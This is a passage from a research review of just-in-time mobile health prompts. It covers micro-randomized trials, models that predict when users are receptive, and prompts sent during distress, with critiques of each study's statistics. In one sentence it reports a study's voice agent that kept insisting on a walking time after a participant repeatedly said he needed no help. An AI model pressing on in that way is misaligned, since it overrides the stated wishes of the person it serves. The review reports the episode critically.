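Users opened the app on 13.1% of evenings when they received the standard message, 12.2% when they received a new one, and 3.6% when they received none. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, researchers can express the causal excursion effect as a ratio of probabilities. After adjustment, a notification made opening the app 3.52 times as likely, with a confidence interval from 2.92 to 4.26.

Over the following 24 hours, the ratio was only 1.26 (1.19 to 1.34). In the raw figures, notifications raised the share of users who opened the app by about 9 percentage points within an hour, but by 6.7 points over the whole day. This suggests roughly a quarter of the extra openings would have happened later anyway.

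Bell and colleagues found no clear decline over the month. They estimated that the ratio shrank by 0.7% a day, but the interval ran from a daily fall of 2.5% to a rise of 1.2%. Compounded over the month, those limits mean a fall of half or a rise of about 40%. The researchers had wanted a sample of 1,200 users for this question but recruited 350. Their result is therefore compatible with either substantial habituation or none.

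Their direct test was equally imprecise. The standard message multiplied the chance of opening the app by 3.50 if the user had also received a notification the evening before, and by 3.94 if not. The two figures were almost the same for the new messages. This pattern would be expected if people tire of identical wording, but the difference for the standard message could easily be due to chance.

The two trials don't contradict each other, because HeartSteps sent about five times as many prompts a day and prompted people to get up and walk, whereas a Drink Less user only had to tap the screen. Together they suggest that habituation is a serious concern for frequent prompts that require effort. Neither gives a rate of decline that a developer could apply to an assistant sending one message a week.

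To address this problem, the HeartSteps team planned its next trial with an algorithm that sends fewer suggestions to someone whose response is weakening. Bell and colleagues propose using their data to give such a system a head start through reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices based on the results of earlier ones.

### Prompts that arrive too late

HeartSteps and Drink Less randomized whether to send a prompt at times fixed in advance, but those times may be bad ones for a prompt. Oralytics, a toothbrushing programme for adults at risk of dental disease, shows how often this can happen. Before its 70-day trial, participants stated their usual morning and evening brushing times. When a prompt was randomly selected, the app sent it at the stated time, and a connected toothbrush recorded when they brushed.

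*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 mornings and evenings when a participant both received a prompt and brushed their teeth. In 47.6% of them, the participant had already brushed when the prompt arrived. Some participants' routines had drifted over the ten weeks, and others had never brushed near the times they had chosen for themselves. This suggests that a user's own settings can be a poor guide to timing, even for a habit as familiar as brushing teeth.

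The system can't wait to see someone pick up the toothbrush, because the brushing data reach it only once a night. It has to predict. Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *SigmaScheduling*, propose moving the decision point earlier when the prediction is less certain:

decision point = predicted time + c × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error, and c is a negative number that the designer chooses. Suppose two people are both likely to brush at about 10 p.m., and c is −2. If σ is 15 minutes for the first person and 90 minutes for the second, their decision points are 9:30 and 7:00 p.m. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, each person will brush after the decision point about 98% of the time. But the second person will usually get her prompt hours early, and she may forget it.

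Gazi and colleagues applied SigmaScheduling to records from 68 Oralytics participants, with an average of 53 brushing times each. They compared it with the usual practice of scheduling everyone's decision point the same number of hours ahead. With an average lead of about four and a half hours, the usual practice placed the decision point before at least eight in ten brushings for about 85% of participants, while SigmaScheduling did so for about 95%. The advantage grew with stricter targets. When the target was only two brushings in three, a fixed lead could do as well or better, because most participants had fairly regular routines.

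This was a calculation on old data, and nobody received a prompt at the new times. Gullapalli and colleagues have since used uncertainty-based scheduling in a new trial. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had stated. The researchers have not yet reported whether better-timed prompts improve brushing.

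The method also needs a habit to learn from. In the older data, it did worse than the stated times for one participant who brushed at erratic times. A system can observe brushing up to twice a day, but an assistant has no comparable record of when a newly bereaved user is ready to hear about counselling.

### Long-term benefit and intrusion

A micro-randomized trial can show whether a prompt changed the next outcome at a certain kind of moment. Such an effect doesn't establish that people were better off months later, and the available evidence gives reason for caution about assuming they were. Alongside the nightly randomization, Bell and colleagues assigned other Drink Less users to a fixed daily message at 11 a.m. or to no notifications at all. The median user stopped using the app after 11 days with either the fixed message or the random schedule, and after 7 days with no notifications.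 These differences were not statistically significant, and the groups were much smaller than planned. Users' drinking records were too incomplete for the researchers to test whether anyone drank less.

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* similarly reports that tailored notifications led people with high blood pressure to use the app more, but did not increase their short-term activity or reduce their sodium intake.

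Statisticians can also use these trials to study later outcomes. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) estimated how HeartSteps suggestions from the first five weeks affected average daily steps in the sixth. The results suggest that the early suggestions may have mattered most for later activity, despite being furthest from it in time. If so, judging each suggestion by activity in the next half hour undervalues the early ones. Six weeks is still a short period for studying habits, and even more so for studying grief.

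Intrusion is harder to measure with these data. HeartSteps let people rate a suggestion with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but when someone left no rating, the team could not tell whether they had seen it. Drink Less did not record when users swiped a notification away. Participants who found HeartSteps intrusive could switch suggestions off, but the trial then classed them as unavailable and excluded those hours when estimating the effect of a suggestion. Researchers could ask people how a prompt felt, but the question would also interrupt them. The difficulty of measuring intrusion matters especially in trials that send prompts to people in distress.

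### Randomizing within a conversation

Most of these trials test prompts that a system initiates, but Qian and colleagues point out that the design also works when a person asks for help. For example, when someone asks for ways to resist a cigarette, that request is the decision point, and the app could randomize the order of its suggestions.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies this idea to an AI system. Students practised therapeutic skills in simulated sessions over five weeks. After each session, the trial randomized whether they received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular utterances. Compared with no feedback and reflection on the whole session, AI feedback with reflection on utterances raised students' ratings of how much they had learned by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale (interval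 0.29 to 2.29). Students gave these ratings for only 91 of 171 practices, so the result could be misleading if they tended to skip the rating after less useful sessions.

This trial randomized what the tool offered rather than when. A developer could randomize timing in a similar way, for instance by having the assistant offer a bereaved user a practical checklist either in its first reply or after one more exchange. Each user would contribute only a few decision points, so the trial would need many users. The developer would also have to exclude moments when either choice might be dangerous, and so would learn nothing about those moments.

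### Tailored timing against random timing

Even a large effect of prompting doesn't show that choosing the time carefully helps. Drink Less sent every randomized notification at 8 p.m. because people already tended to use the app in the evening. The trial showed that a notification at 8 p.m. worked better than none, but the same message at noon might have worked just as well. Bell and colleagues say that their trial can't compare times of day.

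Differences between states are better evidence, but still indirect. In HeartSteps, a walking suggestion raised the step count by an estimated 53% at home or work and only 5% elsewhere. This is weak support for sending walking suggestions only at home or work, because the confidence interval for the difference between locations barely excluded zero and the team treated such comparisons as exploratory.

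Even if the difference is real, it may not justify sending suggestions only at home and work. The excursion effect describes one departure from a schedule that spread suggestions across all locations. If the app moved every suggestion to home and work, people would receive more of them there and might tire of them sooner, so the new rule could lose part of the advantage that justified it.

Researchers can test a tailored timing rule by randomly assigning people to either that rule or the same number of prompts at random times, as some have done with models that predict receptive moments. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a 60-day trial with a related design. One group received no nudges, and another received random messages at random times. For the other two groups, a system chose both the messages and the times, using fixed logic based on survey answers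 for one group and reinforcement learning for the other. This design can show whether the tailored systems work better than random messages at random times, but if one does, its advantage might come entirely from choosing better messages.

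## Predicting receptive moments from phones and wearables

A system can learn to recognise receptive moments only from examples, so researchers first have to decide which moments count as receptive. Most have judged this by whether and how quickly people reply to a prompt.

### What counts as receptive

Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, defined three measures while studying Ally, a chatbot that coaches people to walk more:

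- A just-in-time response is a reply to the chatbot's opening message within ten minutes.
- Response delay is the time between the opening message and the first reply.
- Conversation engagement means replying to at least two messages within those ten minutes.

Researchers can also use self-report, asking people whether they are open to support at that moment.

Ally's iPhone users eventually answered 72% of opening messages, but they answered only 21% within ten minutes and held a conversation after 16%. A model would therefore treat most moments as good if it were trained on eventual replies, but as bad if it were trained on conversations.

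Each measure also reflects things other than receptivity. The ten-minute limit favours people who have their phone at hand, and it counts someone who reads a message at once but answers it after dinner as unreceptive. Response delay is undefined for messages that people never answer, so a model trained on it leaves out the clearest refusals. Eventual replies depend partly on the phone's design. Android users eventually answered more messages than iPhone users, although the two groups did not differ significantly in replies within ten minutes. Künzler and colleagues suspect that older notifications were harder to see on iPhones at the time because they moved to a section that took an extra gesture to open.

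Conversation engagement is a closer measure of whether people use the support, but it may partly reflect politeness, since participants who scored higher on agreeableness held more conversations. Those who scored higher on neuroticism replied within ten minutes more often but did not hold significantly more conversations. With self-report, researchers ask people directly about their willingness, but they get data only from those who answer.

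The ten-minute limit comes from earlier research in which people looked at over 60% of notifications within ten minutes and left the rest for a long time. Künzler and colleagues acknowledge that the right limit could be a few minutes for a prompt about smoking or a couple of days for long-term habits. Even two days may be too short for a bereaved person deciding whether to contact a counsellor.

### The Ally studies

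Künzler and colleagues followed 189 customers of a Swiss health insurer for six weeks. The smartphone app Ally sent them messages two or three times a day, usually at random times within set windows. Random timing let the team observe reactions in a wide variety of situations, according to the trial's protocol, *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App* (Kramer, Künzler and colleagues, 2019).

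People were more likely to reply within ten minutes if their phone was unlocked or they had used it recently. They were less likely to if the phone was fully charged, probably because it had been charging away from them. iPhone users replied more readily when they were connected to Wi-Fi, and when they were walking rather than still or in a vehicle. Android users replied less when something, such as a pocket or bag, covered the phone's proximity sensor, and when they were at places they visited regularly other than home and work. Older participants replied within ten minutes more often than younger ones, and gender made no significant difference.

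Most of these signals show whether the phone is within reach. The researchers did not study mood or other changing psychological states, so their results can't show whether someone holding an unlocked phone wanted advice. The signals also wouldn't help much during a conversation with a chatbot, because the user already has the device in hand.

Differences by time of day are harder to interpret. iPhone users replied most readily between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., but the type of message also changed during the day, with step goals sent in the morning and results in the evening. Participants may have learned which message to expect and replied according to how much they wanted to read it.

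Participants who answered more messages also met their step goals more often, with a correlation of 0.53 over the study. They were more responsive on the day after meeting a goal. Künzler and colleagues suggest a virtuous cycle, though they caution that the data can't establish cause. A free and cheerful week could lead to both more steps and more replies. If so, a model trained on replies might learn to contact people when they are already doing well.

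The team also trained models to predict when people would reply within ten minutes. On iPhones, the model that used both context and personal traits had a precision of 0.38, meaning that people replied in time at 38% of the moments it picked. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of good moments found, was 0.36, a 71% improvement over random guessing (about 0.21). These figures imply that it found roughly a third of the good moments.

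Mishra and colleagues then tested whether predictions of this quality help in practice. They recruited 83 iPhone users through Facebook advertisements for a three-week study with an English version of Ally. They paid participants to keep the app installed but not to reply to it. For each message, the phone randomly chose between sending it at a random moment and timing it with a static model, which the researchers had trained on the Swiss data and left unchanged. From the eighth day, the phone could also choose an adaptive model, which averaged a prediction based on the Swiss data with one based on the participant's own replies.

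| Outcome | Random timing | Static model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within ten minutes | 28.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| Reply at any time | 65.6% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| Conversation | 26.8% | 36.1% | 29.8% |

The static model raised replies within ten minutes by 38% relative to random timing, and the gain was similar when the researchers compared messages sent to the same person. The adaptive model's 15% gain could have been due to chance.

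The comparison probably overstates the static model's advantage. If a model classified the moment as unreceptive, the phone checked again every five minutes. After 31 minutes it sent the message anyway, and the researchers counted that message under random timing, arguing that 31 minutes after a random time is still a random time. But someone who was busy half an hour ago is more likely than average to be busy now. If the phone chose random timing and the static model equally often, as designed, then roughly 200 to 400 of the 1,091 "random" messages were these delayed ones. If the number was 300 and people answered 20% of them within ten minutes, the rate for the other messages would be about 32%, and the static model's lead would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 8. A fairer analysis would count every message under the method that the phone first chose.

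The three methods also diverged over time. Under random timing, the rate of replies within ten minutes fell significantly over the three weeks, while the static model's rate fell only slightly. The adaptive model's rate rose by almost one percentage point a day and passed the static model's after day 19, but this rise was not statistically significant. Its conversation rate rose significantly, by 1.6 percentage points a day. A software bug had kept the adaptive model from running for the first two or three weeks of data collection, so these trends are based on 241 messages to 61 people. They are weak evidence that personal learning works, but they are a reason to test it for longer.

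An earlier trial of a stress-management app found no difference between responses at times chosen by a model and at random times. Mishra and colleagues attribute that result to less useful signals, such as location labels, and to too little data on each person. Their own study shows that choosing times with a model can get more people to answer a greeting, but they did not test whether better timing led anyone to walk more.

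### PULSE

The Ally models used a fixed list of signals, whereas *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) let a language model choose which phone data to examine. The data came from cancer survivors who had answered three short surveys a day for five weeks while their phones recorded movement, location, screen use and estimated sleep. In each survey, people wrote a brief diary entry about what was affecting their emotions. They also said whether they wanted to regulate how they felt and whether they were available for support.

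The researchers tested the system on 4,112 completed surveys from 50 people. For each survey, the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had eight tools for querying the data. It could compare a person's screen use with their usual level at that time of day, look up similar days in their past, or find other participants in similar situations and see what they had reported. It typically made 6 to 12 queries before predicting the person's answers. In a simpler version, the same model received a prepared summary and predicted the answers in one step. The researchers ran both versions with and without the current diary entry.

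They scored predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of "yes" moments the system correctly identifies) and specificity (the equivalent for "no" moments). A system that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however common that answer is.

| Prediction | Summary, no diary | Summary and diary | Agent, no diary | Agent and diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to regulate emotions | 0.507 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.743 |
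| Available for support | 0.542 | 0.552 | 0.713 | 0.722 |

The diary entry improved the agent's prediction of desire by 0.092 but its prediction of availability by only 0.010. This is plausible, since people write about their feelings in a diary, while availability depends more on what they are doing. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should model the two separately instead of merging them into one receptivity score. A chatbot has something like the diary but not the sensors, so it may be better able to tell from a user's message whether she wants to feel different than whether she is available for a suggestion.

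The agent scored higher than the simpler version throughout, but it also had access to more information, including comparisons with each person's usual behaviour, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from letting the model choose what to look at.

To see what a score of 0.713 would mean in daily life, suppose a person is available at 30 of every 100 moments, and the system is right 71.3% of the time for both available and unavailable moments. It would prompt at 21 of the 30 available moments and 20 of the 70 unavailable ones, so about half its prompts would come when the person was unavailable. If the person were available at only 10 moments in 100, the system would send 7 well-timed prompts and 26 badly timed ones.

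Systems with the same balanced accuracy can make different numbers of wrong and correct interruptions. A more cautious system that recognised 90% of unavailable moments but only 52.6% of available ones would also score 0.713. With 30 available moments in 100, it would interrupt wrongly 7 times and correctly 16 times. The decision threshold implies that an assistant for grieving people should probably be this cautious if intruding does much more harm than missing an available moment.

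The agent's stated confidence could help with this. When it predicted whether people wanted to regulate their emotions, its balanced accuracy was about 0.66 for the least confident predictions and 0.92 for those with at least 0.85 confidence. But only 348 predictions reached that level, or about seven per person over five weeks, and some of those would have been predictions that the person did not want to regulate their emotions, so a system that acted only on predictions this confident would rarely make suggestions.

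The availability score may overstate how well the agent picks moments. Wang and colleagues pooled the surveys of all 50 people, so the agent could raise its score by predicting who is usually available as well as when. Suppose Anna is available at 80% of moments and Ben at 20%. A system that always predicts "yes" for Anna and "no" for Ben would have a pooled balanced accuracy of 0.8 without distinguishing one moment from another for either person. The agent could learn such differences between people because, even without the current diary entry, it could see their earlier answers about desire and availability. A product that worked the same way would have to keep surveying its users.

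The study was also retrospective, so nobody received a prompt based on these predictions. In live use, each prediction would take 30 to 90 seconds, which is fast enough for choosing an hour of the day but slow for catching someone between tasks.

### Asking people about their routines

A system can ask people in advance when they will be free instead of inferring it. In *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) had 16 people describe their day to a voice agent that looked for times to suggest a walk. A language model turned each account into a map of events, places and free periods, and the participant then checked the map.

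Many participants found the conversation natural, but the maps contained errors. Of the 221 comments the researchers analysed, 56 were about events that were missing, out of order or at the wrong time. One participant had said he started studying at 2 p.m., but the system listed him as free from 2 to 6. People also described their days in ways that fit poorly into a timetable. For one participant, coding, a meeting and deployment were all part of the same user study, but the system recorded them as separate events.

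Correcting these errors would not have been enough, because participants also rejected some times when they were free. One turned down a suggested time because of her energy levels. Another walked home from work every day and had expected the agent to fit the exercise into that walk. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend that agents attach suggestions to existing routines like this one and back off when someone resists. One participant had told the agent many times that he didn't need help, but it kept insisting on a time.

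The study took place in a laboratory and participants received no prompts afterwards, so it can't show whether people respond better at times they have described. The times people give can also be inaccurate. In the toothbrushing trial, many participants had already brushed by the time they had given as their usual one. Bereavement disrupts routines far more than ordinary drift does, so an account of the woman's week from before her father's death would be a poor guide to the week after it. Asking for a new one would be another demand on her.

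### Answering a prompt and welcoming it

A small study of prompts about food shows that openness to prompts and their usefulness can differ greatly. In *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support for Healthy Food Choices*, Winkens, Sonneveld and colleagues (2026) gave 14 Dutch adults an app called EetWijzer, which for a week sent suggestions near shops and restaurants and at set times of day. After each prompt, the app asked whether they were open to receiving it at that place and time.

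Participants approved of the place in 53 of 54 answers and the time in 51 of 53. By this measure, almost every moment was receptive. But when they rated how much each prompt helped with their goal, they judged 25 of 49 unhelpful and only 11 helpful. At the end, 12 of the 14 participants said they would not continue using the app. Technical faults and battery drain contributed to that, so it doesn't reflect timing alone.

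The near-unanimous openness probably reflects who answered, since someone enjoying dinner with friends could ignore both the prompt and the question that came with it. The app's schedule alone should have produced well over a hundred prompts across the group, although faults kept some from arriving. In the final questionnaire, when participants could consider all the places they had been, 11 named restaurants as a bad place for prompts. They preferred prompts at home and in supermarkets, where they could act on them.

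Participants' accounts of which moods made them open to prompts also conflicted with their ratings in the moment. Eight said they were open to prompts when calm, and eight when stressed. In the moment, participants rated prompts 2.3 out of 5 when relaxed, 2.8 when stressed and 3.2 when happy. Only six ratings came from stressed moments, so these differences can't guide a design, but they show that two kinds of self-report from the same people may disagree.

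In *Theoretically-Based Emotion Regulation Strategies Using a Mobile App and Wearable Sensor*, homeless adolescent mothers wore a band that triggered alerts in response to signs of stress. Some found an alert in a stressful moment opportune, and others found it irritating. The researchers suggest that, for some people, an alert might work better as stress begins to rise. Trials are needed to determine whether acting on signs of distress helps, which is a separate question from whether the alert is welcome.

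Models trained on replies can't predict whether people will welcome the suggestion that follows. Ally's greeting was deliberately uninformative so that its content wouldn't influence replies, but this meant people answered before they knew what was on offer. A model could learn to predict when the bereaved woman would answer "Good evening" without being able to predict whether she would then want a counsellor's name.

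### Missing answers during distress

Unanswered surveys tend to cluster around bad times, so they matter more than they would if they were random. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning*, cite a study of 261 people in which stress and negative mood made a person less likely to answer the next survey. They then asked what would happen if a system used predicted receptivity to decide when to send surveys.

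One study followed 45 healthy adults, mostly women in their twenties, who wore a chest patch and a wristband for ten days. The devices recorded heart activity, sweating, skin temperature and movement, and participants received ten mood surveys a day at random times. The researchers trained one set of models to predict whether people would answer and another to estimate their mood when they did not. Timing surveys by predicted receptivity lowered average reported negative mood by more than 3 points on a scale from 13 to 91, or 0.29 standard deviations, so such a system would tend to reach people when they felt better.

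This biases survey data, and it also means that a system offering support could improve its response rate by avoiding people when they are struggling. The effect King and colleagues found is modest and depends partly on estimated moods that nobody could check. Their participants were also healthy, so the study can't show how large the effect would be among bereaved or depressed people.

The adaptive Ally model shows how the bias could grow. It treated an unanswered message as evidence that the moment had been unreceptive. The app still sent every message within about half an hour, but a system that could withhold messages could learn to stop messaging someone who had stopped replying. It couldn't tell whether that person wanted to be left alone or needed help but felt unable to reply.

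Researchers can also exclude such people before their data reach any model. Künzler and colleagues excluded participants who had answered very few messages, which cut their sample from 203 to 189. Mishra and colleagues avoided this by keeping everyone who started.

Wang and colleagues call the problem the "diary paradox", because diary entries are the most informative data when they exist, but people may not write them at the moments that matter. Their tests without the current diary entry address only part of the problem, because the researchers hid entries that people had completed. At all 4,112 moments, the person had been able and willing to answer a survey. Sensor data may also be missing when diary entries are, if someone leaves her phone in another room or turns it off. Wang and colleagues recommend a live study that includes unanswered surveys, but it would need another way to find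 out how people had felt.

### Privacy costs

Sensing can also deter people from joining a programme. Kramer and colleagues recorded why people declined to join the Swiss Ally study, and 35 of 191 (18%) cited the collection of sensor data. The only more common reason was an incompatible phone, at 19%. The Ally models were therefore trained on data from people willing to be tracked, who may respond differently from others to an automated message.

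People who agree to tracking often set conditions. Participants in the food study generally accepted location tracking if they knew its purpose and had actively consented. Some would share a calendar so that prompts could arrive after a meeting, preferably one that showed only when they were busy. But although all 14 participants had already agreed to tracking, only 6 agreed that the app did not harm their privacy.

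Phone data can be revealing even when it contains nothing anyone wrote. Wang and colleagues point out that it can show where people go, how they communicate and when their sleep is disturbed. After a death, it might show visits to a hospital and then a funeral home, followed by several days indoors. Their system also sent de-identified data to an outside company's language model, which they suggest could be avoided by running models on the phone.

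Less intrusive data may provide some of the benefit. The Ally models in the second study ran on the phone and raised the rate of quick replies using battery level, screen lock, Wi-Fi, physical activity and the time, without location. The PULSE agent could also use location and sleep data. The two studies predicted different things in different people, so comparing them can't show what the extra data added. A developer could find out by removing one kind of data at a time and checking how much worse the predictions became.

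## Trials of prompts and unrequested contact during distress

Designers of mental-health apps often assume that support is best offered when someone feels worst, so their systems send a prompt when they detect signs of distress. A model trained on people's replies may instead learn to contact them when they are doing well.

### What the pooled trials compare

The broadest evidence comes from *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025), a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 2,563 adults. All the programmes aimed to reduce depression or anxiety or improve well-being by delivering support through an app during daily life. Afterwards, users scored 0.15 standard deviations better than comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). If scores follow a bell curve, the average user did better than about 56% of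 the comparison group. The effect was 0.21 for symptoms (0.10 to 0.31) and 0.03 for well-being (−0.19 to 0.25), though this difference could be due to chance.

This doesn't show that choosing the moment helps. Von Lützow and colleagues classified only eight of the 23 programmes as just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs). The rest used simpler triggers, and at least one sent its support at fixed times. The groups also differed in more than timing. Nine studies compared the programme with another intervention, seven with usual care, six with a waiting list and one with no treatment. The benefit was statistically significant only against other interventions, at 0.16, but the differences between the results for the four kinds of comparison could be due to chance.

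The reviewers rated one study at low risk of bias, 18 as raising some concerns and four at high risk. The main problems were missing final measurements and participants who did not follow the programme as intended. Both matter for timing because people who find prompts intrusive may be the most likely to ignore them or drop out, in which case the remaining data would make the prompts look better than they were.

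The paper also concludes that benefits last up to six months, based on an effect of 0.65 in nine studies. That figure is the change from participants' scores before the programme, with no comparison group. People tend to join such studies when they feel bad, and many would have improved anyway, so the programmes' long-term effect is probably much smaller.

### How rarely programmes check receptivity

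A review by van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, found five programmes, as of August 2023, whose developers called them JITAIs: two for bulimia and one each for depression, insomnia and stress in pregnancy. All five measured vulnerability, but only the depression programme also measured receptivity. Its daily survey asked people when they would be free of activities such as driving or walking, so it measured whether they could respond rather than whether they wanted help.

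The designers had also chosen their decision points for practical reasons, such as how many surveys people would tolerate in a day, so Van Genugten and colleagues could not tell whether support arrived in time. They point out that a stressful moment may be a bad time to intervene, and that a programme might do better to wait for an opportunity.

One trial in their review tested the prompts themselves more directly than most. Fifty-five people with bulimia received weekly therapy and recorded their eating in an app, and 29 also received prompts when their entries suggested they were at risk. Both groups improved, and the researchers found no difference between them in symptoms or in the use of skills learned in therapy. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that much of the improvement in such programmes can come from things other than well-timed prompts.

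Commercial apps made even less use of timing when researchers last surveyed them in 2020. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* examined 28 popular apps and found none that adjusted its content or timing to a user's vulnerability or receptivity. Five collected data from the phone's sensors, but only to track progress or completed tasks. None of the roughly 70 publications about the 28 apps tested whether adaptive timing made the apps more effective. The apps may have changed considerably since then.

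### Prompts triggered by stated need

*A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* is the most direct comparison of ways to time an intervention. Its 25 participants were looking for a psychotherapist in Switzerland, and most had mild or moderate depressive symptoms. For three weeks, they received six app surveys a day about negative emotions, stress, loneliness, repetitive negative thinking, and whether it would help to talk to someone about their worries right then.

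From the fourth day, the app could follow a survey with a prompt to seek support from someone they knew. The prompt asked what kind of support would help, showed a list of people the participant had recently been in contact with, and gave a tip on asking well, such as stating one's needs clearly. At each survey, the app randomly chose one of four rules:

- **Fixed threshold:** send a prompt if any of the four distress ratings is at least 5 out of 7.
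- **Personal threshold:** send a prompt if any rating is unusually high for that person.
- **Stated need:** send a prompt if the person says that talking would help.
- **No prompt:** send nothing, whatever the answers.

The app never sent more than two prompts a day. It set the personal threshold at the person's average rating plus twice a measure of how much their ratings usually changed from one survey to the next. Suppose that measure is 0.8 for two people whose loneliness ratings average 2 and 5. Their thresholds are 3.6 and 6.6. The first person would get a prompt at a rating of 4, which would not trigger one under the fixed threshold. The second would get one only at 7, although her usual rating of 5 would trigger one under the fixed threshold.

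| Rule | Prompts sent | Helpfulness (1–7) | Sought support because of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | 46 | 4.65 | 43% |
| Fixed threshold | 221 | 3.49 | 23% |
| Personal threshold | 110 | 3.56 | 22% |

Participants also rated the timing of prompts higher when they followed a stated need, giving them an average of 4.41 out of 7. The average across participants for all prompts was 3.19, which is below the middle of the scale. Prompts that followed a stated need scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on timing than those using the fixed threshold, and 1.21 higher than those using the personal one.

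Some of these differences may reflect who answered. A participant who often said that talking would help may also have liked every prompt more. When the researchers accounted for differences between people, the advantages in timing and in seeking support remained, but the advantage in helpfulness shrank to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant. The analysis of support-seeking also needs checking, because the reported odds ratio of 0.45 for the fixed threshold compared with stated need has a confidence interval of 0.448 to 0.453, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred prompts.

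Each rule was about equally likely to be in use at any survey, yet the fixed threshold triggered almost five times as many prompts as stated need. This suggests that at roughly four in five of the moments the app counted as distressed, the person did not think talking would help. Some of those people may have been wrong, but an app that treats distress as a request for company will usually offer it to someone who has just declined it.

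### Whether those prompts helped

The app sometimes withheld a prompt at random, so the researchers could compare similar moments with and without one. By the next survey, participants reported more support-seeking if they had received a prompt (3.20 out of 7) than if they had not (2.72). Their distress also fell slightly more after a prompt, by 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

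Negative emotion fell by 0.50 points after a prompt and by 0.37 points when the app withheld one. So about three quarters of the improvement after a bad moment would probably have happened without the prompt. When an assistant contacts people at their lowest, it would be easy to mistake this natural recovery for an effect of the contact.

The researchers say in their discussion that prompts increased support-seeking specifically under the fixed threshold. Their results don't support this, because the effect was not statistically significant under any single rule (p = 0.27 for the fixed threshold). They may also have swapped the labels for the fixed threshold and stated need. The fixed threshold triggered far more prompts, yet its test has about 52 degrees of freedom, compared with 211 for stated need, and degrees of freedom rise with the number of observations. If the labels were swapped,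 the largest estimated effect belongs to stated need. So far, then, there is little evidence for the suggestion that a distress threshold catches useful moments people don't recognize.

The researchers have other doubts about their comparison. A person who says that talking would help may be showing both vulnerability and receptivity, and one question can't separate the two. Prompts based on stated need were rare, which may have made each one more welcome. The distress thresholds may have been too low. Someone distressed by a quarrel could be reluctant to contact the people on the list. Only 25 people took part, 22 of them women, and all 25 had discussed seeking support with the researchers before the prompts began.

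Another, simpler reason for the result is that someone who has just said that talking would help has nearly asked for the suggestion that follows. The study therefore supports asking first more than it supports any way of detecting the right moment. Asking also required many surveys. By a rough calculation, the need question led to a prompt about once in every 12 surveys to which that rule applied. Paid participants tolerated such frequent questions for three weeks, but few people would accept them from a chatbot.

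### Support triggered by detected stress

Sensors could reduce the number of questions, although current systems still depend on answers. Bögemann, Krause and colleagues (2026) recruited 215 students with raised psychological symptoms in Germany, the Netherlands, Israel and Poland for *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions*. During three separate weeks, a phone sent the students ten short surveys a day. The system combined their reported mood with heart rate and skin conductance from a wristband, corrected for movement, into a stress score. If the score passed a personal threshold, the phone offered a two- to three-minute exercise in looking for a more positive view of a bad event or imagining a pleasant one coming up.

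The 176 students in the analysis completed 43% of the surveys and 43% of the exercises triggered by stress. The completion rate for the exercises fell from 47% in the first week to 40% in the third and final week. Students could also press a button on the wristband when stressed to trigger an exercise regardless of the score. The researchers analysed only the presses made in the ten minutes before a survey, and 146 of the 176 students made none in those windows.

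Those who did the exercises usually began soon after finishing the survey, about 14 minutes later on average. Bögemann and colleagues take this to mean that high stress did not delay people. But the average leaves out people who never started, who are the most likely to have found the moment unsuitable. The researchers also ask whether people are most receptive when highly stressed, and suggest that the prompts may have felt intrusive or overwhelming.

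They also asked the students to do one exercise each night before bed, without a stress trigger. Students did this on about 2.5 of the six nights each week, or 41%, close to the rate for the stress-triggered exercises. The two requests differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the results show no sign that detecting stress made students much more willing to take part.

The study had no group that received the same exercises at random times, so it can't show whether stress was a good or a bad trigger. The researchers set the stress threshold so that about 40% of surveys in a typical week would exceed it, which means "stress" included much of ordinary life. They had not independently checked that the score detected real stress, and it was only modestly related to students' own ratings of feeling stressed. The system could act only after a student completed a survey, so anyone too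 upset to answer received nothing.

### Which exercise for which moment

The right moment may depend on what the system offers. *Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)* (2026) reports a micro-randomized trial with 72 people at raised risk of mental disorders. They rated their mood four times a day for 16 days, and a short exercise immediately followed two randomly chosen ratings each day. They rated their mood again 30 minutes after each rating.

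Exercises in gratitude and in savouring good experiences lowered negative emotion on average. An acceptance exercise lowered it specifically when it was already high. Cognitive restructuring, which asks people to re-examine their thoughts about an event, improved neither negative nor positive emotion. The trial randomly chose which ratings led to an exercise, so any tendency for bad moods to lift by themselves would have affected the other ratings too and doesn't explain the acceptance result. But the trial tested four exercises on two outcomes, so a finding about one exercise at one level of distress needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

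This, like the MINT diarists' experience of bad days, gives developers some reason to offer less demanding support as distress rises, but not to assume that any one kind of support suits everyone in distress.

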